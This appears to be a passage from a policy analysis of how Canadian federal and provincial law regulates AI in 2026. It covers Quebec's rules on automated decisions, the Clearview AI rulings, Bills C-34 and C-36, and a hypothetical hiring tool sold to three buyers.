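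Some of the government's own advisers wanted a new law. *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that academics wanted Ottawa to legislate immediately, while industry groups favoured light regulation. Dugan O'Neil of Simon Fraser University, who testified in the hour before Scassa, also called for a cross-sector approach. He said that AI can disrupt agriculture, health care and mining at once, while Canada traditionally regulates sectors separately. Two weeks later, Geist told the same committee that the pressure to regulate quickly was "understandable but risky" (*Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities*, 2026).

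A federal statute would have an advantage over shared norms because companies could not simply ignore it. But under the division of powers, it could not govern all AI in Canada. The argument for legislation is much stronger where Parliament's authority is clear, such as over federal departments, defence hiring and products sold across borders. Ottawa does not need an agreement with the provinces to close the gaps in those areas, and Scassa's proposals for co-operation are no reason to wait for one.

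In *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota argue against another comprehensive regime. They think Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies adapt to its rules, so the cost would fall on Canadian technology firms, more than 98 percent of which are small or micro-sized. They would prefer that Canada negotiate mutual recognition, under which an assessment done in one country counts in another. They would keep targeted domestic rules for subjects such as online harms, Indigenous data rights and government use of AI. Osler's *Finding the balance* similarly argues that Canada's general laws already capture many potential AI harms.

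Mutual recognition would help a company that exports to Europe. It would do little about a Nova Scotia company with only local customers, which might never go through a European assessment, or about a system that a provincial ministry built for its own use. It also would not solve the problem Scassa described to the committee, since coordinating voluntary measures does not make anyone follow them.

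Co-operation could in principle cover all of these cases, because each government would act within its own powers, but getting them to agree is difficult. In securities law, the plan for co-operative regulation collapsed even though the Supreme Court had approved it in 2018. Investment Executive's *On AI, Canadian regulators are built to lag* attributes the collapse to provinces that "would not give ground."

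Germany has tried to improve coordination between its federal and state governments through a standing forum, the Permanent Conference of Digital Ministers. Whittington, Thomas and Clinch (2026), in *Governing AI in Federal Systems*, note that the forum cannot make binding decisions and depends on ministers to follow through. But they report that overlapping agreements between governments are seen as particularly important in a federation as decentralized as Canada.

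McInnes Cooper proposed more formal co-operation in *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*. The firm suggested using an organization like the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model statutes, to design a joint federal and provincial scheme. This would fill more of the gap than voluntary norms, because a model statute binds local companies once their province passes it, but any province could decline to pass it.

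Naglie (2026), a former adviser to Ontario's finance ministry, deals more directly with that problem in *Canada's AI Coordination Gap*. He warns that intergovernmental forums tend to "drift into process" unless they have political backing and some means of enforcement. He proposes using the Committee on Internal Trade, where the federal, provincial and territorial governments already negotiate over trade barriers. There, they would agree on basic protections, common templates for risk assessments and incident reports, and mutual recognition in procurement, so that a company could document a system once and sell it to several governments. Ottawa could make some of its program funding conditional on provinces adopting the standards.

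Unlike Scassa's proposals, federal money would give the provinces a reason to agree. But procurement rules affect only what governments buy. A province would still have to pass its own law to regulate the AI that a local employer uses to screen job applicants.

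## The provincial and federal rules that apply to AI now

Quebec has a law that covers an employer's use of AI to screen job applicants, and Ontario has a much narrower one. Parliament has passed no AI statute since AIDA died. In December 2026 the federal government had two bills that would regulate parts of AI, one on online safety and one on privacy, but neither was law.

### Quebec

Law 25 added section 12.1 to Quebec's privacy act for the private sector, and it has been in force since September 2023. It applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing. The business must tell the person this no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, the business must also explain:

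- what personal information it used,
- the reasons for the decision and the main factors and parameters behind it,
- the person's right to have that information corrected.

The person must also get a chance to present their side to an employee who is in a position to review the decision, but the section does not expressly require that employee to reconsider it. A parallel section places the same duties on Quebec's public bodies.

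Section 12.1 applies only to decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing. If a manager reads a program's ranking of applicants and then chooses among them, the section does not apply, although the manager's part would have to be more than a formality. Other duties apply whether or not a person makes the decision. For example, a business must assess the effect on privacy before it acquires or develops a system that handles personal information. But Law 25 is a privacy law and does not require anyone to test a system for bias, which AIDA would have required for high-impact systems.

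Quebec's regulator is the Commission d'accès à l'information, whose members the provincial legislature appoints. It can impose penalties of up to $10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts can impose fines of up to $25 million or 4 percent. The commission has also applied older rules to AI. Green (2026), in *AI on trial*, reports that it blocked a pilot in which the grocery company Metro planned to use facial recognition, without express consent, to identify people suspected of theft or fraud. The commission interprets a Quebec statute on information technology as requiring explicit consent before anyone uses biometrics to verify identity.

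### Ontario and Saskatchewan

Ontario passed Bill 194 in November 2024. It enacted the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, which has sections on AI in the public sector, including municipalities and school boards. Those sections would require public bodies to tell the public about their use of AI, set up an accountability framework and manage the risks, but only for the bodies and in the circumstances that cabinet names by regulation. The government brought the act's cyber security provisions into force in January 2025, but the AI sections will not bind anyone until cabinet proclaims them and writes the regulations. Scassa's complaint about how much AIDA left to cabinet applies at least as well to this act. A cabinet directive on responsible use of AI has applied to Ontario's ministries and provincial agencies since December 2024, but it does not cover municipalities.

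Since 1 January 2026, Ontario's Employment Standards Act has required employers with 25 or more employees to say in public job postings if they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Employers do not have to explain how the system works or why an applicant was rejected.

The larger gap is Ontario's lack of a general privacy law for the private sector. The provincial government proposed one in a 2021 white paper but never passed it, so PIPEDA applies to a Toronto shop's customer data. It does not cover the shop's job applicants, because it protects employees and applicants only in federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines. If the shop has 20 employees, the job-posting rule does not apply either, and a rejected applicant's main recourse is a discrimination complaint under the province's Human Rights Code. Green found no Ontario ruling on facial recognition or data scraping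 comparable to those in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia.

In November 2026 Saskatchewan introduced a bill on deceptive AI content. According to Kervin (2026), in *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*, the bill would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances. The province calls it the first legislative framework of its kind in Canada.

Scassa anticipated this in Green's March 2026 article, where she said that each level of government has a role, but that the provinces had been waiting for federal leadership and "are perhaps getting a bit impatient now." Green presents the remark alongside a count of court and tribunal decisions that mention AI. The federal courts' share fell from 42 percent in 2022 to 16 percent in the first half of 2025, while the combined share of Ontario and Quebec rose to more than half. The count is weak evidence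 that the provinces are regulating AI, because it includes cases such as a benefits appeal by a man who said AI had replaced him at work. The Saskatchewan bill is better evidence for Scassa's remark.

### The Clearview rulings

A province has authority over property and civil rights "in the Province," but many of the companies whose AI Canadians use are in the United States, so whether a provincial law can bind them is also a constitutional question. Courts in British Columbia and Alberta have answered it in cases about Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition database for police.

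The federal, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia privacy commissioners investigated Clearview together and found that it had broken all four jurisdictions' privacy laws. The three provincial commissioners then ordered the company to change its practices, which the federal commissioner had no power to do. Clearview challenged each order in court.

Clearview lost first in British Columbia. According to Torys (2025), the province's Supreme Court held in December 2024 that people's information, even online, is subject to the privacy law of the place where they live. Collecting that information can give a company a "real and substantial connection" with the province, which is enough for the province's law to apply. Clearview needed consent even for photographs on public profiles.

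The company appealed, arguing that the constitution did not allow the province's act to apply to it. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument on 18 February 2026, according to BLG (2026). It used a test that the Supreme Court of Canada had set out in a 2003 insurance case, Canadian Lawyer reports. The judges said Clearview's theory would make any company that gathered personal information with a global search engine "immune from domestic privacy laws," as quoted by The Canadian Press (2026). Clearview had told the commissioner, without saying why, that it could not limit its collection in British Columbia as it had agreed to do in Illinois.

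Alberta's Court of King's Bench reached the same conclusion on jurisdiction on 8 May 2025 (McCarthy Tétrault, *Court of King's Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality*, 2025). Justice Colin Feasby relied on the information being about Albertans and on Clearview having marketed its service to police in the province. He also inferred that some of the images came from servers in Alberta. Clearview had stopped offering the service there, but he noted that it could start again.

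In Alberta, however, Clearview had a second constitutional argument. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the bill of rights added to the constitution in 1982, protects freedom of expression against both levels of government. Scassa, in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, takes the judge's reasoning apart step by step:

1. Copying material from the internet with a bot can be protected expression if it is part of a process that conveys meaning.
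2. Alberta's law requires consent to collect personal information, with an exception for information in publications such as magazines, books and newspapers. The commissioner had reasonably read that exception as leaving out social media.
3. On that reading, a search engine would also need consent to index the personal information on ordinary web pages. The rule therefore restricted more expression than the province could justify.
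4. The judge struck out the reference to magazines, books and newspapers, so that "publication" would mean anything intentionally made public.

Clearview still lost because Alberta's law separately requires a company's purpose to be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The judge accepted the commissioner's finding that Clearview's purpose was not appropriate, and gave the company 50 days to report on its progress in complying.

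The Alberta and British Columbia rulings diverge less sharply than Green suggests. Green says Alberta's ruling effectively opened the door to training AI on public data without consent, if the purpose is reasonable. But the two rulings did not reach opposite results on the Charter. Clearview made a Charter argument in Alberta, and Scassa identifies that challenge as the reason the outcome there differed from British Columbia's. She does think Justice Feasby might have accepted scraping public web pages to train generative AI, because so many people now use the tools. But she calls his solution partial. People often appear in photographs that somebody else posted, and Canadian law lacks the safeguards that apply to this kind of collection in Europe, such as privacy impact assessments.

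The privacy commissioners took a stricter view of one such company, OpenAI. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* describes a joint investigation of ChatGPT by the same four regulators. DWW reports that in May 2026 they concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws in how it first trained its early models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Scassa values joint investigations because they give companies one interpretation of several similar laws. In her view, the Alberta ruling shows that "a common front can be fractured," since the judge relied on a slight difference between Alberta's wording and that of the federal and British Columbia rules. More rulings may follow, as Quebec's courts had not yet decided Clearview's challenge when DWW surveyed the litigation after the British Columbia appeal, and the survey listed no appeal decision from Alberta.

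For the division of powers, the jurisdictional part of these cases matters more than the Charter part. A province does not need Ottawa's help to apply its privacy law to a foreign AI company that collects its residents' data. The Charter limit would remain if Parliament took over the subject, because the Charter binds Parliament too and PIPEDA has a similar exception for published information. To regulate an AI system that uses no personal information, such as one that controls factory machinery, a province would need some other law.

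Scassa told Green that legislators "have been ducking" questions about training data, which involve provincial privacy law and federal copyright law. She said courts were making the law instead.

### Federal law and the pending bills

PIPEDA, which is still in force, relies heavily on consent and was not designed for AI or automated decisions, according to CIPPIC's *Bill C-36* (2026). Blakes adds that the Privacy Commissioner acts largely as an ombudsman and cannot order a company to comply.

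Bill C-36, which the government introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. It is the third such attempt in six years, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. Gowling WLG reports that the bill would allow penalties of up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, and up to $25 million or 5 percent for certain offences. AIDA had the same figures. The bill has provisions on automated decisions but does not include a separate AI statute. Second reading debate had not begun as of July, according to the official record, Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026).

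Bill C-36 would apply to personal information that organizations handle in the course of commercial activities, and to some employees' information. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) describes this scope as similar to PIPEDA's. The government could therefore defend the bill as it defends PIPEDA, under the general branch of the trade and commerce power. But the bill would still leave most workplaces to the provinces, so job applicants at a Toronto shop would gain no protection from it.

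C-36 also depends on Bill C-34, which would create the commission that would serve as its regulator (Fasken, 2026). Cabinet would appoint the commissioner in charge of privacy, whereas the present Privacy Commissioner is an agent of Parliament. The new commissioner would have much stronger powers, but Scassa's concern about the independence of AIDA's enforcer could apply here too.

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, dates from 10 June 2026. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, one reason for the bill is that chatbots can reinforce harmful behaviour or give unsafe answers in sensitive situations. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* says the bill would be among the first Canadian statutes to place safety duties directly on chatbot operators. Operators of large social media platforms and major chatbots would owe a legal duty of care and have to submit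 a digital safety plan to a new commission for approval. The bill would also ban people under 16 from having accounts on a social media platform until the commission approved the platform's plan.

Like AIDA, C-34 leaves a great deal to regulations. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) counts dozens of key issues left to regulations and notes that one MP defended this by saying that settling everything in the bill would have taken 1,500 pages. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), by 5 December the House heritage committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year. The bill has a better chance of passing than AIDA had because the Liberals have a majority.

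The constitutional basis of C-34 is less obvious than that of C-36. The government could defend the rules on child sexual abuse images as criminal law. For the duties on chatbots, it might rely on the trade power again or on federal authority over communications that cross provincial borders, though a court might not accept that a chatbot is comparable to a telephone network. MediaPolicy.ca considers the Charter a more immediate risk, because a blanket ban on accounts for under-16s limits expression. It also notes that a doctor from Toronto's children's hospital asked the committee for better media education and mental health services alongside the bill, and that both are provincial responsibilities.

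The Government of Canada's June 2026 strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, has no legal force of its own. It calls for modern privacy and online safety laws, and C-34 and C-36 followed within two weeks. In areas of provincial jurisdiction, the strategy mostly offers funding, which Ottawa may provide even where it has no power to regulate. The provinces run hospitals and schools, but the strategy promises $200 million for AI projects that improve health outcomes and AI training for more than 3,000 schoolteachers.

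The government also held a consultation on AI transparency, which closed on 22 September 2026. In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) proposed a statute that would make companies disclose their safety policies, the works in their training data and the demands they receive from governments for users' data. He told the government that C-36 was unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. Quebec's rule on automated decisions will be about seven years old by then. He also argued that C-34's duty to label synthetic content would not fully deal with misleading material. If both that duty and Saskatchewan's bill become law, federal and provincial disclosure rules could apply to the same fake video.

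### One hiring tool and three buyers

Suppose a Toronto company sells a program that scores job applications and rejects those below a cut-off. Its customers are a Montreal retailer, an Ontario city and a federal department.

The Montreal retailer has the most to do. It must assess the privacy risks before it acquires the program, and again before it sends applicants' data to Toronto, because Quebec's act requires an assessment when personal information leaves the province. Since the program rejects applicants with no human involved, the retailer must tell them so, explain the decision on request and let them speak to someone who can review it. It could avoid these three duties by having a recruiter make a genuine decision on each application. If it hired for a shop in Ottawa, the job posting would need to include Ontario's AI statement.

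The Ontario city must put the same statement in its public job postings. It does not have to give rejected applicants reasons, and Ontario's privacy act for municipalities excludes most of a city's hiring records. The AI sections of Bill 194 would add duties only if they were in force and the regulations named municipalities.

The federal department must follow the Treasury Board's directive on automated decisions, and the federal Privacy Act covers the applicants' information. Neither province's rules bind the department. It is the only one of the three buyers with an express duty to test the program for bias.

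The Toronto company has few duties. PIPEDA probably applies to its handling of applicants' data, since it processes the data as a business. Quebec's act may also apply for the Montreal applicants, because the company sells to a Quebec employer and handles Quebecers' data. That connection looks at least as strong as Clearview's with British Columbia. The company could then answer to two privacy regulators for the same files. The duty to explain a rejection would still fall on the retailer, which makes the decision.

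None of these laws expressly requires the company to check the program for bias before selling it. AIDA would have required this check if the program was high-impact. Human rights law prohibits all three buyers from discriminating in hiring, but an applicant to the city who wanted to complain may be unable to find out that they were rejected because of the score.
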